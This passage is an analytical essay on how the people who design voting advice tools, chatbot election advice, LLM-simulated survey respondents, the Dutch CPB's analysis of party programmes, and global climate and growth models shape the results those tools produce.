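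The socialists gained most: their share of the advice was more than twice their share of the vote. This doesn't prove that the statements were biased, because people also vote for reasons other than policy. But if the shortlist of 50 statements favours a party, choosing 36 of them at random won't remove the advantage. Whoever writes the shortlist sets the average result, though the person who chooses the final 36 can still move the result above or below it.

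Walgrave and colleagues also tried giving a statement more weight for parties that gave its topic more space in their manifestos. They conclude that this makes the choice of statements matter even more, since the average standard deviation rose from 4.3 to 5.5 points. Most of the rise comes from the liberals, whose standard deviation went from 3.9 to 8.4. For the other four parties, the average standard deviation rose by only 0.4 points. The 8.4 may be a misprint. A share can't fall below zero, so a spread that wide around an average of 7.0% doesn't fit the researchers' remark that the weighted results were also normally distributed.

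In *A perfect match?* (2014), Jonas Lefevere and Walgrave studied which kinds of statement help which parties in the same application. Questionnaires with more statements about classic left-right issues matched more left-wing voters with left-wing parties and more right-wing voters with right-wing ones, but they also favoured the parties with the most extreme positions on that scale. Parties did worse when more of the statements were about salient issues, which presumably means issues salient for the party in question, since the parties can't all lose at once. A designer has to choose how many left-right statements to include, and no number is neutral between moderate and extreme parties.

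Wording is harder to test by re-running a tool, because people might have answered differently if the statements had been worded differently. Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues (2016), in *Positive vs. Negative*, varied the wording in a live application before the 2014 city election in Utrecht, in the Netherlands. Some of the 31,112 users read that the most polluting cars should be allowed in the city centre, for example, and others read that the city should ban them. Across six statements of this kind, users were slightly more favourable to the thing in question when the statement proposed to forbid or stop it (3.08 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.03). Adding or removing the word "not" or "none" in ten other statements made a difference of 0.02. Wording had about the same effect under left-wing and right-wing headings.

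These differences are tiny, but the wording affected some users more than others. With the six "allow or ban" statements, the difference works out at roughly 0.15 points among the users with the least education and interest in politics and 0.02 among those with the most. Holleman and colleagues also say that the effect varied widely between statements, but they seem to have calculated that variation from how much the average answers differed between statements, which is a different quantity. They didn't measure how the wording changed the advice, partly because they thought it would be unethical to give real voters a version worded entirely in one direction. Choosing the statements seems to steer the result much more than wording them does, though the two studies measured different things.

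### From advice to votes

This matters mainly if the advice influences voters. In *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues tested its influence before the British general election of 2024. They sent half of about 3,350 people to an application with 25 policy questions. The other half answered the same questions without advice, so the researchers could work out which party the application would have ranked first for them.

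Right after using the tool, users rated their top-ranked party 1.2 points closer to their own views than non-users did, on a scale from 0 to 10. By the end of the election, about two weeks later, the gap had shrunk to 0.4. The advice made people 3.7 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the top-ranked party, but the effect on how they actually voted was 1.6 points, which isn't statistically significant. The effect on votes was 6.7 points and significant among people who had no clear voting intention beforehand, and practically zero among the others.

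British voters have a reason to ignore such advice, because a vote for a small party seldom wins a seat. When Germann and colleagues replaced tactical votes with the party each voter would have preferred, the average effect rose to 3 points and became significant. They also ran an experiment on people who had found the live application on their own, asking some for their party preferences before the advice and others after it. The results suggested that people outside a paid survey respond in much the same way.

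Combining the British and Belgian figures gives a rough idea of how much a designer could change an election. The Christian Democrats' share of the advice differed by 27 points between the least and the most favourable questionnaire. Suppose that half of all voters use the application, as they do in the Netherlands and Scandinavia, and that each is 6.7 points more likely to vote for the party it ranks first, like the undecided British voters. The Christian Democrats' vote would then differ by

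0.27 × 0.5 × 6.7 = 0.9 percentage points.

With the average British effect of 1.6 points, the difference would be only 0.2 points. Either figure could decide a very close election, but even the larger one is a thirtieth of the change in the advice. That ratio could be quite different for an official preview of two housing plans, where voters have no party loyalties to guide them. Re-running a tool measures how much its output can change, but only an experiment with people can measure how much that change affects them.

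### Asking a chatbot which party to support

A chatbot can give voting advice without a questionnaire or a published formula, so nobody can see which statements it relies on. But researchers can vary the input and see how the output changes. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (2026), Miyazaki and Hall did this in the week before Japan's general election of 8 February 2026. They sent 36,300 requests from invented voters to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each voter had a gender, a region and an urban or rural home, and almost all stated a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on one of 12 issues. The model had to search the web and name one of 11 parties.

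The voter's opinions affected the recommendations far more than personal details did. Depending on the model, a voter who opposed amending Japan's pacifist constitution was 37 to 98 percentage points more likely to be recommended the Communist Party. Changing the voter's gender changed the chance of a recommendation for the conservative Liberal Democrats by at most 7 points.

All five models tended to recommend the Communists to voters with left-leaning opinions, though not on every issue. They rarely recommended the party to voters who wanted to abolish the sales tax on food, for example. The general pattern is odd because wherever the Communists took a left-leaning position, at least one other party, usually the Social Democrats, took the same one. On relations with China, the Communists told a newspaper that they neither supported nor opposed closer ties, while the Social Democrats were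 in favor. Yet a voter's support for closer ties made GPT-5 Mini 60 points more likely to recommend the Communists, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 42 points more likely. It made the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast 12 and 23 points more likely to recommend the Liberal Democrats instead.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which sources the models could read. The Communist Party's website and its newspaper, Akahata, are free and open to AI search tools, while Japan's major newspapers have put up technical barriers. The models often cited the party's site and sometimes classified Akahata as independent news. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) gives this explanation for the result and recommends that election commissions publish party positions in machine-readable form.

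Miyazaki and Hall's own re-runs are evidence against this as the main explanation. In March they repeated the requests to four of the models with web search switched off. GPT-4o Mini and Grok favoured the Communists about as much as before or slightly more, but the effect became much weaker in the other two. They also tested the strongest models of the time. A left-leaning opinion raised GPT-5.4's likelihood of recommending the Communists by 56 points with search and 60 without it, and Claude Opus 4.6's by 43 and 42. The two Grok versions also cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, yet showed some of the largest shifts towards the Communists. The explanation could still be partly right if the models picked up the party's open website during training, but switching off search can't test that.

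The order of the parties could also have contributed. Every request listed the eleven parties in the same order, with the Communists ahead of the Social Democrats and Reiwa Shinsengumi, the two parties whose positions are closest to theirs. A model that settled ties by taking the first suitable name would produce the same pattern. Shuffling the list would be an easy check.

Miyazaki and Hall isolated the effect of letting Grok search posts on X as well as the web, which changed no party's share of the recommendations by more than 2 points. Other differences between the models mattered more, including whether they named a party at all. When the voter stated no opinion, Gemini declined to name a party 66% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 55%. Grok never declined, and recommended the Liberal Democrats in 41% to 50% of cases.

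AI voting advice doesn't favour the left everywhere. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy views and priorities of 6,022 German survey respondents. The model recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and hardly ever recommended the left-wing Die Linke or its splinter party, the BSW. Following the advice would still have brought most respondents' votes closer to their policy views. The formula also depends on choices somebody made, so the factor of 1.5 measures how much the two tools differ, not which is the better guide.

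Miyazaki and Hall used invented voters, so their study can't show how many real voters followed such advice. Yamil Velez, Donald Green and Semra Sevi reported in 2025 that chatbots built to give voting advice informed young voters without party ties but rarely swayed them.

### Simulated people and results shopping

Someone simulating a population with a language model also has to pick the model, decide what to tell it about each person, and set its temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested how much such choices matter. The study started with 85 real people who had answered two questionnaires, one about whether people generally get what they deserve and one about their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Cummins then varied four choices, including whether the model answered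 all the questions at once, which gave 252 versions of the simulation.

Among the real people, the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.26. In the simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a strong link, no link or a link in the opposite direction. The most accurate version gave 0.24 at a temperature of 1, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

With only 85 participants, the correlation among the real people is also uncertain. Cummins estimated this uncertainty by repeatedly splitting them into two halves. The correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, and the simulations' correlations typically differed from a half's by 0.26. By that standard, a simulation was about as good as a survey of another forty people. But someone with a simulator can get 252 answers and choose among them, instead of the single answer a survey would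 give.

Cummins then ran 66 versions of a well-known simulation of Americans' answers to an election survey, using 500 respondents. The original researchers had scored their simulation at 0.72, where 1 is perfect, for how well it reproduced the links between people's answers, such as the link between religion and voting. The new versions scored between 0.23 and 0.84. Newer models weren't reliably better than older ones.

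Using the version that best matches data from real people is an obvious remedy, but it doesn't always work. Cummins tested it by choosing a version on half of the respondents and checking it on the other half. In the election survey, the chosen version scored 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the second. The remedy failed with the 85 people, where the chosen version's estimate of the correlation was off by 0.003 in the first half and by 0.38 in the second. It also needs plenty of human answers to a similar question, and a city that asks simulated residents about an unfamiliar plan may not have any. Cummins studied only survey answers, so simulations in which the agents interact could be more or less sensitive to such choices.

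*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with American survey data and found that giving a model the same facts about each person in a different order, with the same wording, could change its estimate of public opinion by 10 points or more. The models relied heavily on stereotypes about party supporters and did worse on less common groups, such as Black Republicans. If a simulated vote puts support for the compact plan at 45%, reordering the facts in the prompt could change the result from a loss to a win.

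In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) use the term "results shopping" for commissioning one simulation after another until a preferred result appears. They describe it as a risk for political parties, whose factions compete for authority. They don't report a case of it, but they cite the British Labour Party's experience as evidence that factions may use or leak findings from human focus groups selectively.

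Someone who re-runs a simulation with different settings may need only a few runs to get the result they want. Suppose that simulated support for the compact plan averages 45% and varies with the choice of settings, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the results follow a bell curve, a single run has a 16% chance of showing a majority. The chance of at least one majority is 82% with ten unrelated choices of settings and 97% with twenty. Researchers can also favor the result they expect without meaning to, if they check their settings only after a surprising result.

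Novelli and colleagues would let parties use simulations to compare campaign messages when a mistake would do little harm, but want them to consult real people when the stakes are high. Claudio Novelli told Karpas that a party shouldn't, for example, rely on a simulated focus group to decide whether to enter an alliance. That rule limits the damage from a simulation that is wrong by accident. It does less to prevent results shopping, because a faction can use a favourable simulation to win an internal argument before the party consults anybody. Novelli and colleagues say it also matters who commissions the simulations, who can see the raw outputs and who decides between conflicting findings. A party leader who receives only the tenth report can't know about the other nine unless someone has to disclose them.

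## Forty years of official previews: the Dutch analysis of party programmes

Since 1986, the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB), a government agency, has published estimates before elections of how each party's plans would affect the economy. It uses conventional economic models, not AI. No other public institution comes as close to showing a whole electorate simulated consequences before it chooses. The CPB shares the selector's role with the parties, which decide what proposals it simulates, while the CPB sets the baseline, the assumptions and the measures.

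Three parties took part in the first edition, which was 25 pages long. The twelfth, CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* ("charted choices", 2025), covers ten parties in 308 pages.

### From programme to table

The bureau publishes its rules before its results. For the November 2023 election, CPB's *Startnotitie Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* (2023) set out the rules in August, about three months before the results came out. A selector who fixes the method before seeing the plans can't choose it to favour a particular party. The theory of rational persuasion assumes roughly this kind of commitment.

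Each party then turns its programme into specific proposals and sends them to the bureau, which does a basic check of whether they are lawful and workable. In 2021 the bureau processed 1,457 proposals from ten parties in three months. According to the press release for CPB's *Charted Choices 2025-2028* (2023), it had less time in 2023 and left out proposals worth less than €200 million, double the earlier threshold.

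All parties get the same baseline, the bureau's own forecast for unchanged policy. The models add the direct effect of a party's proposals and then the knock-on effects. In the 2025 edition, for example, the plans of the liberal party D66 would directly increase the 2030 deficit by 0.8% of national income. Knock-on effects, such as the tax revenue from faster growth, would offset 0.5 percentage points of that, so the deficit would be 2.8% instead of the baseline's 2.5%.

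Some of the assumptions are unrealistic. The bureau assumes that each party wins a majority and governs alone, which never happens in the Netherlands, as NL Times (2017) pointed out. It gives every party's proposals the same gradual phase-in and mostly ignores the difficulty of carrying them out. It therefore warns readers not to treat the results as forecasts and says they are mainly useful for comparing parties. It also says they aren't voting advice.

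The table shows some of the 2025 results for five of the ten parties. Purchasing power is for the median household, and deficit and debt are percentages of national income.

| | Poverty in 2030 | Growth in purchasing power per year | Deficit in 2030 | Public debt in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged policy | 2.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 126% |
| GroenLinks-PvdA (left) | 1.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 130% |
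| NSC (centre) | 2.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 154% |
| D66 (liberal) | 2.3% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 127% |
| VVD (centre-right) | 3.5% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 107% |
| JA21 (right) | 2.6% | 1.1% | 3.6% | 114% |

In the bureau's calculations, the VVD's programme leads to the highest poverty and the lowest debt of the ten parties. GroenLinks-PvdA's programme leads to the lowest poverty and the fastest growth in purchasing power. A report that showed only one of these measures could make either party look best, or put the VVD last, without changing any of the bureau's figures.

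### Who takes part

Participation is voluntary, and the bureau invites only parties that already have seats in parliament. Ten parties took part in 2021, eight of the 26 that ran in 2023, and ten in 2025. The participants represent a shrinking share of voters, even though their number has stayed about the same. They held 99% of the seats in the outgoing parliament in 2012 and 82% in 2021. Based on the results of the preceding elections, their share was 69% in 2023 and 66% in 2025.

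In 2021, Geert Wilders's far-right PVV, the far-right Forum for Democracy and the Party for the Animals refused to take part (NL Times, *Political parties want higher burdens on companies in election plans*, 2021). Four more refused in 2023: the Socialist Party, the minority-rights party Denk, the farmers' party BBB and NSC, a new party led by Pieter Omtzigt.

Several parties explained why they refused. Dutch News' *More parties say no to manifesto economic impact checks* (2023) reports that the Socialist leader didn't want a tug of war over a percentage point of growth. The Party for the Animals objected that not everything of value can be expressed in money, and Omtzigt had long argued that the CPB had too much influence on policy. BBB's Mona Keijzer called the exercise a "ridiculous simplification of reality" in a television interview quoted in Vrij Nederland's *Onderhandelen kost geld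 (en dus ligt de formatie stil)* (2024). NSC and BBB took part in 2025, but the PVV, which had taken part in 2010 and 2012, refused again.

The PVV and NSC both refused the analysis, yet the PVV won the 2023 election with 37 of the 150 seats, and NSC, a new party, won 20. They might have done even better with good figures, but refusing clearly didn't ruin them. The theory of unravelling predicts that voters treat silence as bad news, so refusing should lose a party votes. But a party that rejects the models on principle has a reason for silence unrelated to its own figures, so voters can't tell whether it is also hiding something.

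The refusals did cause problems after the election. The PVV, NSC, BBB and VVD tried to form a government, but only the VVD had let the bureau analyse its programme. Vrij Nederland wrote that it was no surprise that their talks about money went badly.

### How poverty became a measure

For most of its history, the analysis didn't report how many people would be poor. When the CPB evaluated the 2021 edition, people it interviewed said poverty was among the subjects that got too little attention. The CPB made a poverty figure a standard part of its work on incomes in the summer of 2022, and first included it in the programme analysis in November 2023.

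The VVD's plans did well on the new measure in 2023. According to CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028*, they would have lowered poverty, partly through policies taken over from the government's budget. In October 2025 the VVD was the only one of the ten parties whose plans would raise poverty, from 2.8% of the population in 2026 to 3.5% in 2030. The party wanted to freeze social security benefits for two years. VVD MP Eric van der Burg conceded that poverty would rise and said, "We are making different choices" (Dutch News, *Election watch*, 2025).

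Under the VVD's plans, poverty would rise by 0.7 points, from 2.8% to 3.5%. Under unchanged policy it would fall to 2.6%, so the plans add 0.9 points compared with that baseline. In a country of about 18 million people, 0.7 points is about 126,000 people and 0.9 points is about 162,000. Frans Timmermans, the leader of GroenLinks-PvdA, seems to have used the larger figure. In *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau*, the columnist Arnout Jaspers (2025) describes him complaining angrily on television that the VVD would push more than 150,000 people into poverty.

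Comparing poverty with its 2026 level also made some parties look better. The bureau writes that poverty falls under almost all the parties, which is true compared with 2026. But under BBB, JA21 and the small Christian party SGP, it falls to 2.6%, exactly the level expected if policy doesn't change. The end date matters too. JA21 matches that level in 2030, but the bureau expects its plans to increase poverty later, because the party would raise its new household allowance in line with prices instead of wages.

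The definition of poverty also changed between analyses. In May 2024 the CPB projected that the incoming coalition's plans would reduce poverty to 4.7%, according to Dutch News' *Dutch coalition deal short on detail, big on doubtful cutbacks* (2024). The new definition probably accounts for most of the drop from that figure to the VVD's 3.5%. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, an opposition member also blamed it for the lower figures. Voters who remembered the old numbers could not easily compare them with the new ones.

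Adding the measure clearly gave politicians and journalists a figure to discuss, since nobody could have asked Van der Burg about the 3.5% if the bureau hadn't calculated it. This is some evidence that a selector can draw more attention to a subject by measuring it. But a plan to freeze benefits is easy to attack without a projection, and nobody measured whether voters thought more about poverty.

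The episode is even weaker evidence about votes. In the election two weeks later, the VVD lost two of its 24 seats and GroenLinks-PvdA, which had the best poverty figure, lost five of its 25. We don't know how either would have done without the measure. Researchers could find out more by showing some randomly chosen voters the report with the poverty figures and others the same report without them.

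After the election, D66, the VVD and the Christian Democrats (CDA) formed a coalition, and CPB and PBL used the same measure to assess its agreement. *Analyse Coalitieakkoord 2026-2030* (2026) estimates that the agreement will raise poverty by 0.2 percentage points, to 2.7% in 2030, although the programmes of D66 and the CDA would each have lowered it compared with the baseline. Voters had seen each party's plans separately but not this combination.

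### What critics object to

The bureau's own *Evaluatie Keuzes in Kaart 2022-2025* (Overvest, Meijerink and Messelink, 2022) gives the most detailed account of the complaints. It reports interviews with seven parties, five ministries, four journalists and three outside experts. Nearly all of them found the analysis useful, mainly because it forces parties to be specific. The bureau had also invited the three parties that refused to take part in 2021, but none of them was among the seven, so the parties' praise comes from those that had already accepted the method.

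One complaint is that the rules favour parties that want to change little. Proposals normally had to be permanent, so a party couldn't count a one-off investment unless it was temporary by nature. Some parties said the bureau applied this rule too strictly, putting less conservative parties at a disadvantage. One party left out a temporary proposal because it thought the rules forbade it, but the bureau accepted the same proposal from a rival. Overvest and colleagues reply that it is hard to tell afterwards whether the bureau was too strict, and that it should apply the exception carefully next time.

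Other rules help ambitious parties. The CPB assumes that a government can completely overhaul the tax system within four years, though it admits that this may be impossible. Ministries also told the evaluators that the CPB was sometimes too generous about what was workable. On the right, a column in Wynia's Week argues that the CPB wrongly gives every party the same underlying growth trend, which would deny credit to a party whose plans raise that trend. The complaints from both sides make a simple bias towards the status quo less likely, though they don't prove that the method is neutral.

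The baseline for healthcare causes disputes too. Care spending would grow by €16.1 billion by 2030 if policy doesn't change, and by €6.4 billion under the VVD's 2025 plans. An opponent can call the €9.7 billion difference a cut, even though spending would still rise. Several people told the evaluators that the baseline was too high or favoured care over other spending. Overvest and colleagues answer that it follows the government's intended policy, but grant that this policy isn't neutral between care and other spending. They also record a complaint that the bureau gave many healthcare proposals a budgetary effect of zero when it didn't know the effect.

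### Writing plans for the model

Critics also say that parties design their plans to score well. The bureau answers that this does no harm if the models describe the economy correctly, since a plan that does well in a good model should also do well in reality. The problem arises when a party exploits an unrealistic feature of a model. The bureau checks for this, and in 2021 it replaced numbers for long-term economic effects with arrows, which leave parties less to fine-tune. But the arrows are coarse. In the 2026 coalition analysis, a single climate arrow covers any emissions cut between about 70% and 75% by 2040.

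Parties can also submit proposals they don't really support. In 2025 the television programme Nieuwsuur compared JA21's manifesto with what the party had sent to the CPB. Dutch News lists the differences:

- The manifesto abolished the flight tax, and the submission only cancelled an increase.
- The manifesto promised a corporate tax rate of 20%, and the submission used 22%.
- The manifesto set aside €12 billion for housing and infrastructure, and the submission €500 million.
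- The manifesto kept two public television channels, and the submission abolished public broadcasting.

The party's leader called the calculations "a separate project". JA21's figures in the table above are therefore correct for a programme the party never offered to voters.

The CPB doesn't look for such gaps. *Charted Choices 2022-2025* explains that comparing every statement a party makes with its submission would be unfeasible, so the bureau relies on journalists and critical party members to notice differences. In this case journalists did, two weeks before the vote, but a reader who saw only the CPB's report would not have learned of the gap.

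The bureau may also influence parties through the catalogues of possible policies and their estimated effects that it and other planning bureaus publish between elections. The catalogues available in 2021 contained about 550 options, and more than a third of these appeared in that year's programme analysis. Parties told the evaluators that they used the catalogues when writing their plans. Some would have proposed the same policies anyway, but this is stronger evidence of agenda-setting than any evidence about voters. A party can submit a policy from the catalogue more easily than one it has to invent and defend. Some interviewees wanted more innovative options, such as a wealth tax.

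The report itself probably has less direct influence on voters. Most interviewees thought it was too difficult for the general public, and one description of it was "really something for nerds". Parties and journalists also thought the 2021 edition had less impact than usual because it came out after the leaders' debates had begun. But the evaluators didn't interview ordinary voters, and people who never open the report can still hear a poverty figure from it on a talk show.

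### How far to trust the differences

A simulated ranking is only useful if the differences between parties are larger than the model's errors. *Evaluation of Dutch election programs* tests this for five programmes with a core version of one of the bureau's models. Some numbers in the model, called parameters, are estimates, so the study ran the model many times with randomly drawn values for them, a method called Monte Carlo analysis. The range of projected outcomes was "surprisingly small", though the study still advises caution when parties score about the same.

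This is reassuring about errors in the parameters, but the analysis varies nothing else. It doesn't test whether the baseline is wrong, the measures are poorly chosen or a different model would give different results. The bureau puts more trust in the direction and relative size of the differences than in the exact results. By that standard, we can take the gap in poverty between GroenLinks-PvdA and the VVD seriously, but can't read much into the 0.1 percentage points between the CDA (2.5%) and BBB (2.6%).

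For public debt, the 2025 edition also reports probabilities. The chance that debt exceeds 100% of national income in 2060 is 75% under unchanged policy, 60% under the VVD's plans and 89% under NSC's. These probabilities show the uncertainty better than a single projection for a date 35 years away, but the edition gives none for poverty.

### Three bureaus and their different measures

The complaint about money has changed the analysis most. According to Dutch News' *CPB analyses eight election manifestos, public finances stable*, parties that stayed away in 2023 called the models "neo liberal" and said they covered only the financial side of policy. The evaluation gave a more specific example from the 2021 edition, which counted the cost of spending on education and science but not the possible benefits. The 2025 edition includes measures of how well educated people are, housing, access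 to care, climate and nitrogen pollution.

The last two come from another government agency, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL), which had earlier published its results together with the CPB's in 2010 and 2012 and separately in 2021 and 2023. A second assessor lets voters see effects that the first doesn't measure. In 2025, for example, BBB's plans would make the economy grow slightly faster than the baseline (1.4% a year instead of 1.3%) and leave poverty unchanged, but the environmental results show that greenhouse gas emissions would rise.

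But separate assessments were hard to compare. In 2021 the CPB's baseline included policy up to November 2020, while the PBL's stopped in May. One reported results for 2025 and the other for 2030, and they defined costs differently. Parties also struggled to work out what to send to whom.

Separate assessments also let parties choose how much to reveal. According to the CPB's English summary, only five of its eight participants in 2023 also had their programmes assessed by the PBL. The CDA, the SGP and JA21 did not. When the two bureaus worked together in 2025, all ten parties got results for climate and nitrogen, which showed that JA21's plans would increase emissions. But voters lose a check in a joint analysis, because bureaus that agree on their assumptions are less likely to expose each other's mistakes.

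The third bureau, the Netherlands Institute for Social Research (SCP), studies living conditions and social differences. In September 2026 it assessed the government's budget with the other two bureaus in PBL's *Reflectie brede welvaart* (2026). They credit the budget with investments in education, housing and nature, among other things, but also find that the country isn't on course to meet its climate targets, that debt will rise in the long run, and that cuts to care and social security hit vulnerable groups harder. Readers with different priorities can find all of this in one document, which makes it harder for the government to present only the favourable findings.

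Adding measures to an analysis doesn't help if nobody submits the proposal. The CPB and PBL based their analysis of the 2026 coalition agreement on the coalition's budget table and a few environmental rules. They left out other plans, including new rules for housing. When members of the Tweede Kamer asked what the coalition's intended tax on capital gains would cost, the CPB replied that it had made no estimate because its analysis covered only what was in the table.

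## Case histories: world models and climate scenarios

In the Dutch analysis, the parties supply the plans and the bureau calculates the consequences. Nobody submits plans for the whole planet, so researchers who simulate its future must also choose the plans. Their choices have shaped worldwide debates about economic growth and global warming.

### A book about collapse

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, sold millions of copies. The four worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and wrote the book for the Club of Rome, a group of business leaders, scientists and officials. Their model, World3, treated the world as a single unit and simulated five quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, industrial output, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. Industrial growth, for example, raised harvests but also used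 up resources and added pollution, which later cut harvests and shortened lives. Because the damage was delayed, the simulated world could grow well past the level it could sustain.

The book showed about a dozen runs. The "standard run" assumed that the world would keep working much as it had since 1900. In that run, industry ran short of resources, and output and population collapsed before 2100. With twice the resources, growth lasted longer, but pollution caused a collapse. The researchers then added recycling, pollution controls, higher farm yields and better birth control, and growth still ended before 2100. The simulated world settled at a stable and fairly comfortable level only when people also deliberately stopped the growth of population and industrial capital, starting in 1975. Starting in 2000 was too late to reach a stable level.

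The order of the runs is part of the argument, because readers see one technical remedy after another fail before they see a remedy that works. But World3 could test only the remedies its makers had built in. It used a single average for the whole world, so it couldn't simulate transfers of food or capital from rich countries to poor ones. Meadows and colleagues said the runs weren't exact predictions, but most of the public debate was about whether and when the world would collapse.

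### The Bariloche answer

Latin American researchers objected to World3 before *The Limits to Growth* came out. Herrera, Scolnik and colleagues (1976) recount in *Catastrophe or New Society?* that the idea for a rival model came from a 1970 meeting in Rio de Janeiro, where participants discussed the MIT group's work. The Fundación Bariloche, an Argentine research institute, agreed to build it.

Herrera and colleagues objected mainly to the baseline. World3's standard run contrasts a tolerable present with a terrible future, but nearly two thirds of humanity already lived in poverty. The group wrote that, for these people, the predicted catastrophe had already happened. They also rejected the idea that extending present trends is neutral, since it takes the present distribution of power for granted. They called their own model openly normative. They started from the goal of an egalitarian,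 "essentially socialist" world and used the model to test whether that world was physically possible.

| | *The Limits to Growth* | Bariloche model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How long can growth continue? | Can the world meet everyone's basic needs? |
| Geography | one world | developed countries, Latin America, Africa, Asia |
| Main obstacle | physical limits | unequal power within and between countries |
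| Starting assumption | present trends continue | egalitarian policies begin by 1980 |
| Main measures | population, output, food, resources, pollution | life expectancy, food, housing, education |

The Bariloche model divides each region's economy into five sectors: food, housing, education, capital goods, and everything else. At each step, it distributes workers and capital among the sectors to maximise life expectancy at birth. Herrera and colleagues chose this measure over national income because it reflects general living conditions and responds strongly to the model's other variables. The choice affects the result, since maximising life expectancy will move investment from cars to food, which maximising national income might not do.

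Herrera and colleagues concluded that the society they proposed was materially feasible. Most developing countries could meet everyone's basic needs in little more than a generation, though Asia would run short of farmland. The researchers also concluded that improving living conditions is the only adequate way to slow population growth. The runs are weak evidence for this, because the model already contained a link between living conditions and population.

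The Bariloche modelers did not try to show how the world would get from its current politics to the society they proposed. They also analyzed minerals, energy and pollution separately and found no absolute limits for the foreseeable future, so none of the model's five sectors could run out of minerals or be harmed by pollution. World3 left out redistribution, and the Bariloche model left out resource exhaustion. Each group had arguments for its omission, but someone who saw only one set of runs would not have learned from them that the other concern existed.

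The history contains good evidence of agenda-setting. The Bariloche researchers thought physical limits were the wrong subject, but they still had to begin their report by arguing about them. Their own question never became as famous. According to *Resignifying “the old” and reconfiguring “the new”*, an article on Latin American political sociology, people recognise the Bariloche report only as the ideological counterpart of *The Limits to Growth*. The MIT model's effect on public opinion is harder to judge, because the oil crisis began a year after the book appeared and would have made people worry about resources anyway.

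### Finding the cheapest pathway

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess climate research for them. Its reports on how to limit warming draw on integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy, land use and the climate together. To find a pathway to 2°C of warming, for example, modellers first make assumptions about population, income and the cost of each technology. They then set a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that the world may still emit. Many of the models look for the cheapest way to stay within it:

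minimise the sum of C(t) / (1 + r)^t over all years t, with total net emissions no higher than B.

Here C(t) is the cost t years from today, B is the carbon budget, and r is the discount rate, which makes later costs count for less. Other models set a price on carbon and simulate how markets respond, which also favours cheap options.

The word "net" makes a large difference, because a tonne of CO2 removed from the air in 2080 cancels a tonne emitted in 2030. If removal costs $200 a tonne in 2080, then at a discount rate of 5% it counts as 200/1.05^50, or about $17, in 2030. The cheapest pathway therefore postpones any cut that would cost more than $17 a tonne in 2030 and removes the carbon 50 years later. At a discount rate of 2%, the removal counts as about $74, and many more cuts are worth making in 2030. Economists disagree about the right rate, partly because it depends on how much weight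 to give to costs that fall on future people. A selector can thus use the discount rate to change how much removal a pathway contains without changing any assumption about the technology.

### How carbon removal entered the scenarios

Modellers relied most on a technology called bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Farmers grow crops that absorb CO2, power stations burn the crops, and engineers capture the CO2 and bury it. *The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) describes how BECCS became part of the main climate scenarios.

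The IPCC's earlier scenarios began with stories about how society might develop, and modellers worked out the emissions that would follow. In 2006 the panel decided to leave scenario-making to outside research groups, so that it would assess knowledge but not produce it. For each of the next set of scenarios, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), modellers started with a figure for the extra energy that the atmosphere traps in 2100, in watts per square metre, and looked for ways to reach it.

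At an expert meeting in 2007, participants debated whether the lowest pathway should be 2.9 or 2.6 watts per square metre. Only one modelling group had produced a pathway as low as 2.6, and even that group doubted that it was technically feasible. Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others replied that leaving it out would itself be "policy prescriptive", because governments would never see that future or the policies leading to it. A committee was appointed to check the pathway's logic and calculations, and four modelling teams reproduced it. All four relied heavily on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), which nobody had tested at close to the necessary scale. The committee recommended the pathway, and it became RCP2.6.

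Because all four teams assumed that BECCS would be available, reproducing the pathway was a weaker test than usual. Their agreement showed that the pathway followed from the assumption, but not that the assumption was sound. Beck and Mahony point out that the criteria for scenarios had also changed. Earlier scenarios had to be socially plausible, whereas RCP2.6 had to be technically sound and reproducible. They think BECCS might not have passed the older test.

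RCP2.6 seemed to show that the world could still limit warming to 2°C, and Beck and Mahony argue that this helped governments to adopt the goal of "well below 2°C" in the 2015 Paris Agreement. RCP2.6 also made overshoot, in which the world exceeds its carbon budget or temperature limit and removes the excess later, an ordinary part of policy discussions. Beck and Mahony say such pathways have a "world-making" power because they affect which futures people can imagine and therefore act on. Overshoot shifts burdens to future generations and requires less of high-emitting countries in the near term. Behavioural change and deeper social change received little attention, partly because a carbon price drove most of the pathways.

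In *Imagining the corridor of climate mitigation*, Beck and Oomen (2021) extend the argument, calling the IPCC a "corridor maker" that narrowed the debate to a few pathways that modellers considered technically feasible and cost-efficient. Livingston, Thoni and Beck (2024) report a similar pattern in *Making warming worlds*, a study of a United Nations forum where experts and negotiators discussed the long-term temperature goal. The scientific and technical approach favoured numerical targets and sidelined questions about who would gain and lose, though some participants challenged it.

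### Mapmakers and navigators

The economist Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on reducing emissions, has defended a different view of the IPCC's role. In this view, according to PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, scientists are mapmakers who lay out pathways to alternative climate goals, and policymakers are navigators who choose the route.

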